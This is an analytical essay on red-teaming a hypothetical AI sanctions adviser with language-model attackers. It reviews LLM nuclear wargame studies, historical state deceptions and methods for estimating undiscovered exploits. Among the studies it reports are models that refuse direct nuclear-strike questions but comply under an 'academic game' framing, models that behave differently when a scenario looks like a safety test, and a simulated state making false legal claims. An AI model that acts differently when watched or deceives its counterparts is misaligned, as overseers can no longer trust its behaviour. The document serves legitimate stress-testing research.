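### How much of this comes from the game?

Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more escalatory action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that made a concession while its opponent kept fighting would therefore lose territory. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, each leader was told that it would lose allies if it backed down, and in another that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. Real leaders hear such arguments too, but usually from advisers who disagree with one another. The models' refusal to concede anything may result as much from these instructions as from the models' own tendencies.

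League and Dawson (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, tested a game with fewer instructions. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, which had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, but not nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear use.

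League and Dawson suggest that the objectives written into a game cause the escalation, more than any disposition in the models, but they ran each version only a few times and say that is too few to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways. It specified no goals at first, and it let players make up their own moves instead of picking from a menu, which is closer to the open-ended wargames that Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Shall We Play a Game?*. League and Dawson do not know which of the two differences mattered.

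Panda and Reddie (2026) offer the rival explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy, which models learn from, are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to calm a war down or end it after limited nuclear use. Both explanations could be right, since a model might have learned a lot about coercion but use it only when it has something to win.

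More recent models also respond strongly to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more often after a prompt that primed them for coercion. Mistral Large 3 escalated in 5.3% of rounds without the prompt and 20.6% with it. Escalation fell sharply under a framing that stressed norms. Chinese and Western models differed in their patterns of escalation, so the result could depend on which model the testers choose for B.

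The simulated B in the sanctions case always has an objective, so League and Dawson's first two versions are a poor guide to how it would behave, and their third is closer. The testers should vary how they state the objective. They could tell B only that it values the province, then that it must keep a route back into the province, and then that its government will fall if it loses the province. If B cheats only under the last instruction, A learns something about when the risk arises, though the finding may apply to the model and not to the state it plays.

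### Small changes to the prompt

Some changes that alter a model's play would make no difference to a government. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear crisis and changed only the language of the prompt. The first nine rounds were scripted, and each model decided only the tenth. The paper's subtitle suggests that asking in Japanese can change the advice. If testers write B's instructions in English because they work in English, that choice may therefore affect the result.

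In the same study, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A tester may need the same framing to get a model to play a dishonest B, but the framing could also change the model's behavior, because a model may take risks in a game that it would not recommend to a government. Models may also respond differently when a scenario looks like a safety test, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports an effect of this kind.

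*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that models can make different decisions when a crisis prompt is reworded or simply run again, a problem that *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) also examines. The benchmark therefore repeats its questions and shuffles the order of the answers. It also uses real states instead of invented ones, which brings it closer to actual decisions but can introduce bias. It describes an earlier evaluation, based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. If testers name B as a country that the model disfavours, the model may play it as a villain. They could run each scenario once with the real name and once with an invented one, and compare how often B cheats.

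### Comparing models with students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared language models with MBA students in four teaching simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu. Except in the wildfire simulation, they then discussed the results and chose again. The researchers gave six models the same briefings and menus, and counted how often each model chose the same action as the students.

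| Model | Same choice in round 1 | Same choice in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

In the first round, the best models matched the students' choices about half the time. Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. In the second round, every model's result was roughly in that range. We would also need to know how often two groups of students agree with each other to judge whether 54% is high.

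The fall in the second round may be due to the published prompt, which asks a model to choose for every country and for both rounds in a single answer. The students had heard and discussed the first-round results before they chose again, while a model using that prompt had to plan its second move without knowing those results. The study is therefore weak evidence that models drift away from human judgement as a crisis develops. It does show that a model planning everything in advance is a poor substitute for people who respond to events, which an adaptive counterparty also has to do.

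Solopova and colleagues also found that between 34% and 38% of the models' main arguments were about stability and de-escalation, and that the models seldom justified an action in openly adversarial terms. This suggests that a model may struggle to play an insincere B, but the totals may hide some adversarial reasoning. GPT-4o sorted the arguments into categories that the researchers had defined. The category for stability and de-escalation also included deterrence, the balance of power and signals to adversaries, and no category covered deceiving or exploiting another state. The instructions also asked each model to act as an analyst at a think tank and decide for all the countries at once, which gave it little reason to think like a government trying to outwit another.

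All the models escalated between the first round and the second. The students did too, but less than some of the models. Students are an imperfect standard, because matching a class of MBA students on every question would not show that the models behave like the government of Russia.

### NATO attachés against a simulated Russia

The National Security Institute at George Mason University used more experienced judges. In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played a game against ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, which took the role of Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchoring, with a naval escort, in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The NATO team decided by majority vote, and the model made one decision per turn for five turns.

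Many of the model's moves were grey-zone tactics, which use pressure and deception short of open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The allies disagreed about whether to press on or hold back. The attachés and outside experts found this mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action realistic.

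The model also claimed a "Scientific Safety Zone", citing the 1974 convention on safety of life at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones, but the allies still had to work out how to answer the claim in public. Wolfe counts this as a success, because a false but plausible legal argument is a good grey-zone move, and later lists it among the model's factual errors. The report does not show whether the model made the false claim deliberately or got the treaty wrong. On another turn it made a mistake that did not help Russia, offering Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

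The difference between a lie and a mistake matters to A's testers because a model that invents a treaty by accident may also invent a railway line to the undeclared site, and a plan that depends on that line will not work. The simulator has to check what B can physically do, regardless of the model's output. The game's supervisor checked the model's moves only for obvious errors and impossibilities, and still let both the safety zone and the Polish gas through.

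The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia reviewed the game. Their main criticism was that the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never used personal contact between leaders to put pressure on an ally, and escalated in measured steps. The specialists expected Moscow to be more volatile and to make sudden, disproportionate moves. Participants also felt the model sometimes kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did.

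Wolfe traces much of this to the prompt. It penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. It gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight among Russian institutions but did not describe how he takes decisions or what risks he accepts. Events could change the weights, but only by small steps such as 0.1, too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game under rules that rewarded escalation. This model, which was penalised for escalation, never threatened to use them. The models and scenarios also differed, but the contrast is a good reason to read the prompt before drawing conclusions about a model's character.

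The criticism affects the faking costs. The specialists said that for Russia's leaders, avoiding humiliation often outweighs material costs and benefits. Suppose the same is true of State B. Depot inspections cost a sincere B only 2 on the analysts' list, but the humiliation of having foreign inspectors in its bases might add another 9. Together with the withdrawal, the evidence would then cost B 14, so B would refuse relief worth 10 even though it meant to keep its word. An insincere B might accept a cost of 12 to fake compliance if the alternative were a public climbdown. A rational opponent working from the list would accept the relief if it were sincere and wouldn't fake compliance if it were insincere.

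The specialists also thought that the simulated Russia was too efficient. Its military, diplomatic and economic moves always fitted together, whereas real Russian operations suffer from poor communication, corruption and supply problems. Such an opponent may find exploits that a real B would fail to carry out. The testers can partly correct this by adding delays and failures to the simulator, such as late trucks or a local commander who talks to a journalist.

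### Data about models or about states?

Panda and Reddie object in principle to learning about human crises from games between language models. They define a wargame as "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions". Human players bring professional habits, institutional knowledge and attitudes to risk that they may never mention in an interview, and the discussion after the game helps to bring these out. In their view, running more games between language models does not help, because the games still produce data about language models instead of people.

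League and Dawson agree that games between models show much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. They also warn that running one model a thousand times measures that model very precisely, including its biases, and that those biases can be detected only by comparing the model with something outside it. But they think machine decisions are worth studying in their own right, because future decisions may come from teams of people and AI systems. If B's foreign ministry uses a language model to plan its deception, data about language models is partly data about B. That data is less informative about B if B uses a different model from the testers, or if its ministers ignore the model's advice.

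The objection is strong against any forecast of what B would do. A cannot infer from Payne's 95% how often two nuclear powers would use nuclear weapons, or from the average honesty of Claude's signals how often governments keep their word. The objection is weaker against a stress test. Panda and Reddie say that the mistake is to treat wargaming as "a search for best-response strategies across a defined action space", but that fairly describes what A's testers want from an attacker. They are looking for plans that would beat the adviser, which is a separate matter from how a human minister would feel about those plans.

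### Typical behaviour and usable exploits

A simulated B can be judged by whether it behaves as a state typically would or by whether it finds exploits that a state could use. Most of the wargames provide evidence about the first, but the tests of the adviser depend mainly on the second.

Suppose a language model playing an insincere B uses the undeclared site in 20% of runs. If the testers treat this as a forecast, they will calculate A's expected payoff as 2 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the adviser will seem worth having. But if real insincere states would use the site 80% of the time, A's expected payoff is 2 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.2, and A would do better to refuse everyone. The forecast is reliable only to the extent that the model behaves like the states it represents, and none of these studies shows that it does so closely enough.

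The exploit does not depend on the 20%. The site gets past every check and leaves B better off, whether a language model, a search program or a person devised the plan. Analysts can confirm this by hand, as the Go expert did with the trick that beat KataGo.

A model can also meet the first standard without meeting the second. Like an opponent anchored to human play, a model that perfectly reproduced how states usually behave might never try the one trick that works on this adviser.

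Unrealistic behaviour can still spoil a search for exploits, and testers should worry more about a simulated B that is too honest or too cautious than about one that is too ruthless. If the model is more cooperative than a real B, it may never look for a way to cheat, and the adviser will seem safer than it is. The same can happen if the model is too rational to pay for a fake that costs more than the relief, which is one reason to run some attackers that gain from A's losses. If the model ignores bad roads and corrupt officers, the search will turn up exploits that B could not carry out. Checking exploits by hand takes analysts' time and should catch most of these false alarms, but it can't reveal an exploit that the model never tried.

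None of these wargames measured the second standard directly. The players faced each other or a team of attachés, and none had a fixed adviser to probe over many rounds. Only the simulated Russia came close to manufacturing evidence, with its staged footage, but the game did not specify what resources staging it would take or test whether analysts would have believed it. Like the studies of broken promises, the wargames are therefore better evidence of models' willingness to deceive than of their skill at it. The testers could measure that skill using the adviser with a planted weakness, as long as the model also has something to hide and somewhere to hide it.

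## Comparing simulated exploits with what real states have done

A backtest checks whether the attackers can find gaps that real states found, rather than weaknesses that the testers planted. The testers recreate the circumstances of a past deception in the simulator, give the attackers the role of the state responsible, and see whether the attackers arrive at the same trick. Nobody appears to have documented a state deceiving an AI adviser, so the cases must involve states that deceived human analysts or the compilers of statistics.

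For each case, the testers need to know what the observers looked at, what the state did about it, what resources that took and how the truth came out. Few cases have official documents on all four.

### Three physical deceptions

In the mid-1950s the United States knew little about the Soviet air force and relied on the few occasions when Moscow displayed it. At a 1955 display, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, what appear to have been the same 10 Bison heavy bombers flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, giving the impression of at least 20. Because some of an air force's planes are always out of service, 20 in the air implied a fleet of up to 40. The 10 were probably every Bison yet built, so the implied fleet was up to four times the real one.

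American estimates of future Soviet bomber strength then rose sharply. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that the estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. He blames thin information and mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military would want, so the display may explain only part of the error. Photographs from U-2 spy planes and closer study of aircraft factories brought the estimates down by 1958. Some versions of the story are more dramatic. In a 2012 post on Arms Control Wonk, for instance, the planes pass six times. The testers should base their case on the cautious version.

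In December 1995, American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test at India's Pokhran site in satellite images and gave a warning, as Clark recounts in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (2021). India's tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 took the United States by surprise. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, explains that India had learned from being seen in 1995 and had hidden its preparations much better. It adds that satellite images could still have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. The Week (2018), an Indian magazine, quotes an account saying that the basic method was to keep activity at the site to a minimum. The magazine also points out that anyone can calculate when a satellite will pass over a given area.

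The third case, Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, is the closest to the sanctions example because it concerns compliance with an agreement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but let either side test a missile at those ranges from a fixed land launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft.

The main source is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement issued by the US intelligence director's office (ODNI) in late 2018. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as permitted on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher on land. Coats thought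 Russia also expected its tests of legal missiles at the same site to provide cover.

Russia denies violating the treaty. According to Coats, Russian officials did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its designation, and they then said that its range was legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* dates that publication to late 2017. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that Russia's indirect way of developing the missile may partly explain why the Obama administration released no conclusive evidence earlier. Coats did not disclose how the United States found out, so the testers have to leave that part of the case blank.

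### Growth figures and rankings

Statistics on economic growth show how much governments exaggerate, but not how any one government did it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth with changes in night-time light seen by satellites, which generally increases with economic activity. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after he allowed for many other differences between countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

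The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the research, gives an example in which a government reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%. Over ten years, reported growth would total about 31%, compared with actual growth of about 22%. The estimate uses data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and it cannot show that a particular government falsified its figures for a particular year.

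The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) reviewed the index for the Bank in *Doing Business* and wrote that some countries reportedly gamed it by changing minor technical points with little effort. Bank staff also told the reviewers they believed officials in several countries had instructed the local lawyers and accountants who supplied answers for the index. However, the reviewers knew of no publicly documented case of such pressure.

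The scandal that led the Bank to scrap the index took place inside the Bank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how Bank staff looked for a way to improve China's position shortly before publication. Adding Hong Kong's data would have raised China to 70th, but the Bank's leadership ruled this out for political reasons. Using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, instead of a weighted average, would have raised other countries too. The staff finally changed three data points where they could defend a different reading, and China rose from 85th to 78th.

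Machen and colleagues, whom the Bank hired to investigate, found that the pressure came from the Bank's leadership. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reported that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking, but the investigators say their review does not imply improper conduct by any government's officials. The change to China's rank therefore does not belong in a backtest of what states do, although it shows in detail how people searched for the least noticeable way to move a score.

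None of these sources puts a price on the deception, so the costs below are rough judgements.

| Case | Evidence proxy | Exploit | Likely cost | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet flypast | Bombers seen at a display | The same aircraft pass more than once | Fuel and rehearsal | Spy-plane photographs and a study of factories |
| Indian nuclear tests | No visible preparations at the test site | Little activity and better concealment | Slower work | India carried out the tests |
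| Russian missile (US account) | Range and launcher in each flight test | Long range from one launcher, short range from the other | A few extra flights at most | US intelligence, by undisclosed means |
| Growth figures | Officially reported growth | The government overstates it | Almost nothing | Comparison with night-time light |
| Doing Business | Local experts' answers about regulations | Minor technical changes, or pressure on the experts | Low for the changes, unknown for pressure | Accounts that reviewers heard |

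The flypast and the missile are specific enough to simulate. The Indian case is usable if the testers invent some details of the concealment. The growth figures don't provide an exploit to reproduce, but they help testers judge when governments exaggerate. The changes to Doing Business could provide a generic case with no named country, but the testers should mark that case as weaker evidence.

### What the deceptions have in common

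In the three physical cases, most of what the observers saw was real, but they drew the wrong conclusions from it. The bombers flew past, the missile travelled the distances the Americans recorded, and there was little to see at Pokhran.

The exploits also depended on observers judging each observation separately. An observer who recorded each bomber's tail number would have noticed the repeats. An analyst who looked only at the launcher or only at the range in each Russian test would have found nothing wrong. A satellite can observe a site only when it passes overhead. An adviser could have the same weakness if it scored the withdrawal, the pledge and the inspections separately and then added the scores.

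In the bomber case and the growth study, the correction came from evidence the government did not control. Soviet officials controlled the display but could not stop high-altitude photography of their factories, and a finance ministry that writes the growth figures does not control how bright its country looks from space. A could get similar evidence by keeping one kind out of the deal. For example, it could monitor fuel deliveries near the province without mentioning them to B or basing relief on them.

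Such evidence may become less reliable once governments are judged by it. The Becker Friedman Institute calls night-time light largely immune to manipulation, which is plausible for years when governments had little to gain from showing more light. Germany's PREVIEW later used night-time light to rate countries' risk of conflict, so a government could try to improve its rating by leaving the street lights on.

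Garthoff observes that American analysts treated Soviet forces and intentions as fixed facts to discover, and rarely recognised that Soviet programmes might respond to American policy, including policy based on the analysts' own estimates. Any adviser can make this mistake, and testing one on a fixed test set repeats it by leaving out how states might respond to the adviser's estimates.

### What the simulator would need

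The physical cases fit classes of move that the testers have already built. The flypast is a form of staging, and to simulate it, the simulator must record sightings separately from aircraft. The simulated observer also needs a rule for estimating the total number of aircraft from sightings, because in the real case the allowance for grounded planes doubled the effect of the trick.

Russia's testing of the 9M729 missile was a form of splitting, since Russia divided one prohibited test into two that looked permissible. To reproduce this, the simulator must allow rules with exemptions that depend on intentions, and it must include legal programmes that B can cite as an innocent explanation.

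The Indian case is about timing. Simulating it requires satellite schedules that B can calculate, a delay between taking an image and analysing it, and a record of earlier warnings. B learns what A can see when A issues a warning. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a 1998 New York Times article headlined "U.S. May Have Helped India Hide Its Nuclear Activity". According to Coats, Russian officials kept demanding information to work out how the United States had detected the missile. The simulated B should therefore be able to ask A why it refused relief, and A should lose some secrecy by answering.

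The two remaining cases show that the list of classes was incomplete. Overstated growth belongs to a missing class, false reporting, in which B supplies a figure that A cannot immediately check. The Doing Business case suggests another, pressure on the people who gather or score the evidence. In the sanctions case, B might report that it had demobilised 3,000 soldiers who never existed, or threaten the local contractor who chooses which roads the inspectors take.

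### Rebuilding a case

The observer in a backtest should follow the rule that real observers used at the time. The testers want to know whether the attackers can find a trick that worked against that rule, and a modern adviser might not fall for it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the date on which the state had to decide, and list what it knew then, with a source for each item.
2. Write down the observer's rule, the actions available to the state and what each would have cost.
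3. Change the names, places, equipment and numbers, but keep the relationships between them.
4. Define in advance what would count as the same exploit.
5. Enter the historical plan by hand, and check that the simulator allows it and that it pays.
6. Run the attackers with a fixed budget, and count the cases in which enough of them find the exploit.

To simulate a case like the 9M729, the testers could write a scenario about drones. Two invented states have agreed not to build ship-launched drones that can carry more than 50 kilograms. Either may test a drone with a heavier load from land if the drone is for use on land. The simulated state wants a heavy drone for its ships. It has the text of the agreement and knows that the other side watches its test flights, but it doesn't know whether the other side compares one flight with another.

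An attacker reproduces the exploit if it tests the same drone with heavy loads from land and light loads from a ship. It doesn't have to build other drones at the same site, since that was only extra cover. If it bribes an inspector instead, the testers should confirm the plan and record it as a separate exploit, not a reproduction.

Deciding what the state knew takes more care. Soviet leaders knew that foreigners prized their air displays, so the simulated state should know this too. The CIA history does not show that Soviet leaders knew about the analysts' allowance for grounded aircraft. Giving the simulated state that number could make the trick look more valuable than it did to them.

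The testers also need to set a number for "enough of them." If a single success counts, they could improve the result by running a thousand attackers, even if no attacker got better. They might run 20 attackers on each case and require at least three to succeed. They should also report the share that succeed, because a case solved by 18 attackers is more informative than one solved by three.

When the attackers miss an exploit, the fifth step helps the testers find out why. If the testers could not enter the historical plan, the simulator lacks a move. If they could enter it but it lost money, the price list or the state's goals are probably wrong. The testers can blame the attackers only if the plan can be entered and makes money.

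One team should finish building the simulator before a second team shows them the real cases. Otherwise the builders will remember the flypast and include an action for flying the same planes twice, making that exploit trivial to find.

Testers should be able to use the same rebuilt cases to check whether the adviser is too suspicious, by adding innocent versions. An adviser that catches every historical deception by distrusting everyone would fail these. In one version, a drone state could really be developing a heavy drone for use on land. The World Bank investigation includes a real example of unsupported suspicion. A senior official thought Azerbaijan's government had improperly influenced the people who supplied its data. An internal check confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had three of them left out, which helped to lower its score by nearly two points. He maintains that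 this was correct.

### Models that have read the history

The training data of language models includes accounts of the bomber gap and the Indian tests, and Clark mentions a 2018 Hindi film about the tests. A model that reproduces one of these deceptions may therefore be repeating its training data instead of devising the deception itself. Changing the names helps only a little, because ten large aircraft circling a reviewing stand are easy to recognise even in an invented country.

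This kind of contamination is a problem when testers use the backtest to judge whether the attackers could find new exploits. It does no harm in an attack on the adviser, because real states also read history, and a remembered trick that works still reveals a real weakness.

The testers can check whether the model is recalling a historical trick by changing the case so that the trick fails. Suppose the foreign observers at the air display photograph the number on each plane's tail. An attacker repeating the story will fly the same planes past again and get caught. One responding to the changed case may repaint the numbers between passes or fly at dusk. The testers can also ask the model after each run whether the case reminded it of a real event. A "yes" is informative, but a model can draw on something it has read without naming it, so a "no" proves little.

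Invented cases are a cleaner test. People who know the field design an agreement with a hidden weakness, confirm by hand that the exploit works, and never publish it. The invented cases should be about as hard as the historical ones, which could perhaps be checked by giving both sets to human players first. Suppose the attackers then find 7 of 12 historical exploits but only 2 of 12 invented ones. Memory would be a likely explanation, but if the two sets were equally hard for the attackers, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time.

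Recent cases help if their details became public after the model's training data ended. Such cases are hard to find because official accounts take years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that US intelligence had needed six years to determine that Russia was in violation. The World Bank changed China's data in October 2017 but did not publish the investigation until September 2021. By the time a recent case is well documented, the next generation of models may have been trained on accounts of it. Newly declassified files on old events could also help, as long as the trick itself had stayed secret until then.

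### What 7 out of 12 means

Suppose the testers assemble 12 exploits and the attackers reproduce 7, or 58%. With so few cases, luck matters a great deal. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

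(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 7/12 and *n* = 12, the interval is wide, so the attackers might find anywhere from about 32% to 81% of the exploits that states use. With 28 successes in 48 cases, the share would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 44–71%.

Twelve cases are therefore too few to choose between similar attackers. If a new attacker reproduces 9 of the 12, its confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%, which overlaps heavily with the old attacker's. Comparing the two case by case is somewhat more informative. If the new attacker reproduces every case the old one did and two more, it is probably no worse, but two extra cases are too few to prove that it is better.

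The calculation also wrongly assumes that the 12 cases are a random sample of the exploits that states use. Historians can study only deceptions that somebody discovered or that the state later revealed. India's concealment, for example, is known because a nuclear explosion ended the need for it. The sample therefore excludes deceptions that are still working, which may well be of kinds that the attackers would also miss. The 58% is best read as a score on known deceptions.

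Exploits from the same case, like results from closely related attackers, are not independent. For example, an attacker that works out how to use the fixed launcher in the Russian case is likely to work out how to use the mobile one too.

### Estimating how many exploits nobody has found

A backtest compares simulated attackers with what real states have done. The testers also want to know how many exploits remain in the current adviser. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often one kind of attacker would succeed, but not an estimate of how many different exploits exist. Testers can estimate that number with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

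Testers can estimate the total number of exploits the way an ecologist estimates the number of fish in a lake. The ecologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half of a second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish. For exploits, two groups attack the same adviser without seeing each other's results, and the testers count the exploits that both groups found.

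Suppose language models find 20 exploits, human experts find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The experts found 10 of the models' 20, or half. If they also found half of all the exploits there are, the total is 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

The two groups have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different exploits, so about 5 of the estimated 30 remain undiscovered. This is a rough figure. A common correction for small numbers gives a total of 29.5, with a 95% interval that extends to about 36, so 11 could still be undiscovered even if every assumption holds.

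The most important assumption is that an exploit found by one group is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, some exploits are easy and both groups find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the adviser has 40 exploits. Ten are obvious, and both groups find all of them. Of the other 30, the models find 10 and the experts find 5. By chance, about 2 of these will be the same, so the overlap is 12, and the method gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. Together the groups have found 23 different exploits, so the estimate implies that 2 remain undiscovered, when the real number is 17.

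Shared blind spots are a worse problem. If neither group thinks of putting pressure on the inspectors' contractor, both lists will lack every exploit of that kind, and the overlap between them won't reveal the gap. This could easily happen if the models learned from books by the same experts, or if both groups use a simulator without contractors. The testers should recruit groups that think differently, such as auditors, customs officers and people who have run deceptions for an intelligence service.

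The groups must also not divide the work. If the experts avoid what the models have covered, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Counting variants of one trick as different exploits has the same effect, so the testers should count the adviser's mistakes instead of individual plans.

Like the discovery rate, this estimate does not measure damage. Any one of the five remaining exploits could bring a state full relief even if its army never left.

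### Would real states find more exploits or fewer?

A real government has secret capabilities, which are hard to simulate because they are missing from the analysts' price list or priced wrongly. The testers can give some attackers an unexpected advantage, such as one hiding place that A cannot observe or one action at a quarter of its listed cost, and measure how much A's loss rises. They should limit these advantages, because analysts can also overestimate a rival, as American analysts did in the 1950s when they credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of bombers that it never built.

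Real governments can also wait for years. Coats said that Russia probably began covertly developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s and finished its flight-test programme by 2015. India carried out its nuclear tests almost two and a half years after American analysts detected its preparations. A simulated B that plays a single ninety-day agreement cannot wait that long.

Insiders may be a state's greatest advantage. According to Alfaro and colleagues, nine of the 15 staff on the Doing Business team told the Bank's auditors that they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of those complied. The pressure came from their own managers, but people who score evidence do not seem to resist pressure reliably. The Bank also sold governments advice on how to improve their scores while it was scoring them. If A's contractor both maintained the adviser and advised B on complying with the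 agreement, B could learn the rule without stealing anything.

Deception is also harder for real governments because a complicated fake needs many people to do their jobs and keep quiet. The attachés and specialists who judged a simulated Russia thought it was too well coordinated. Suppose each person who knows about the undeclared site has a 1% chance of exposing it before relief arrives. B spends 7 in any case and gains 10 only if nobody talks. With 20 people, the secret has an 82% chance of surviving, and B expects a net gain of about 1.2. With 50 people, the chance falls to 61%, and B expects a net loss of about 1. B breaks even at around 36 people, which is few for moving and guarding the equipment of several brigades.

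That calculation may overstate the risk of leaks. The Doing Business staff feared retaliation, and the allegations about the 2018 edition emerged only in 2020. In a state that imprisons whistleblowers, the chance that each person talks could be much lower than 1%. The testers should try several probabilities and see which ones make B give up.

How much a state fears exposure depends on the consequences it expects. India planned to reveal its tests, so it needed secrecy only until the explosion. According to the United States, Russia kept denying the violation and deploying the missile for years after US officials first raised the issue. Exposure deterred neither state, but both are on the list because they went ahead. States that considered a deception and dropped it for fear of getting caught rarely leave a public record.

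Domestic politics can discourage deception or encourage it. A government may be unable to stage even a false withdrawal if its own public would see it as a real defeat. But Martinez found that the gap between reported growth and night-time light is larger where governments have stronger incentives to exaggerate or face weaker constraints. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), lists such cases, including years of low growth, the period before elections and the time after a country loses its eligibility for foreign aid. The testers could run B just before and just after an election, changing the value of relief to match.

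These considerations do not simply cancel out, because bureaucracy, leaks and politics affect how often a state will use an existing exploit, while secret capabilities, patience and insiders can create exploits that the testers never see. A low estimate of how often B would cheat is therefore a reason to fix a known weakness later than others, but not to leave it in place, particularly when the repair takes as little work as comparing two test flights.
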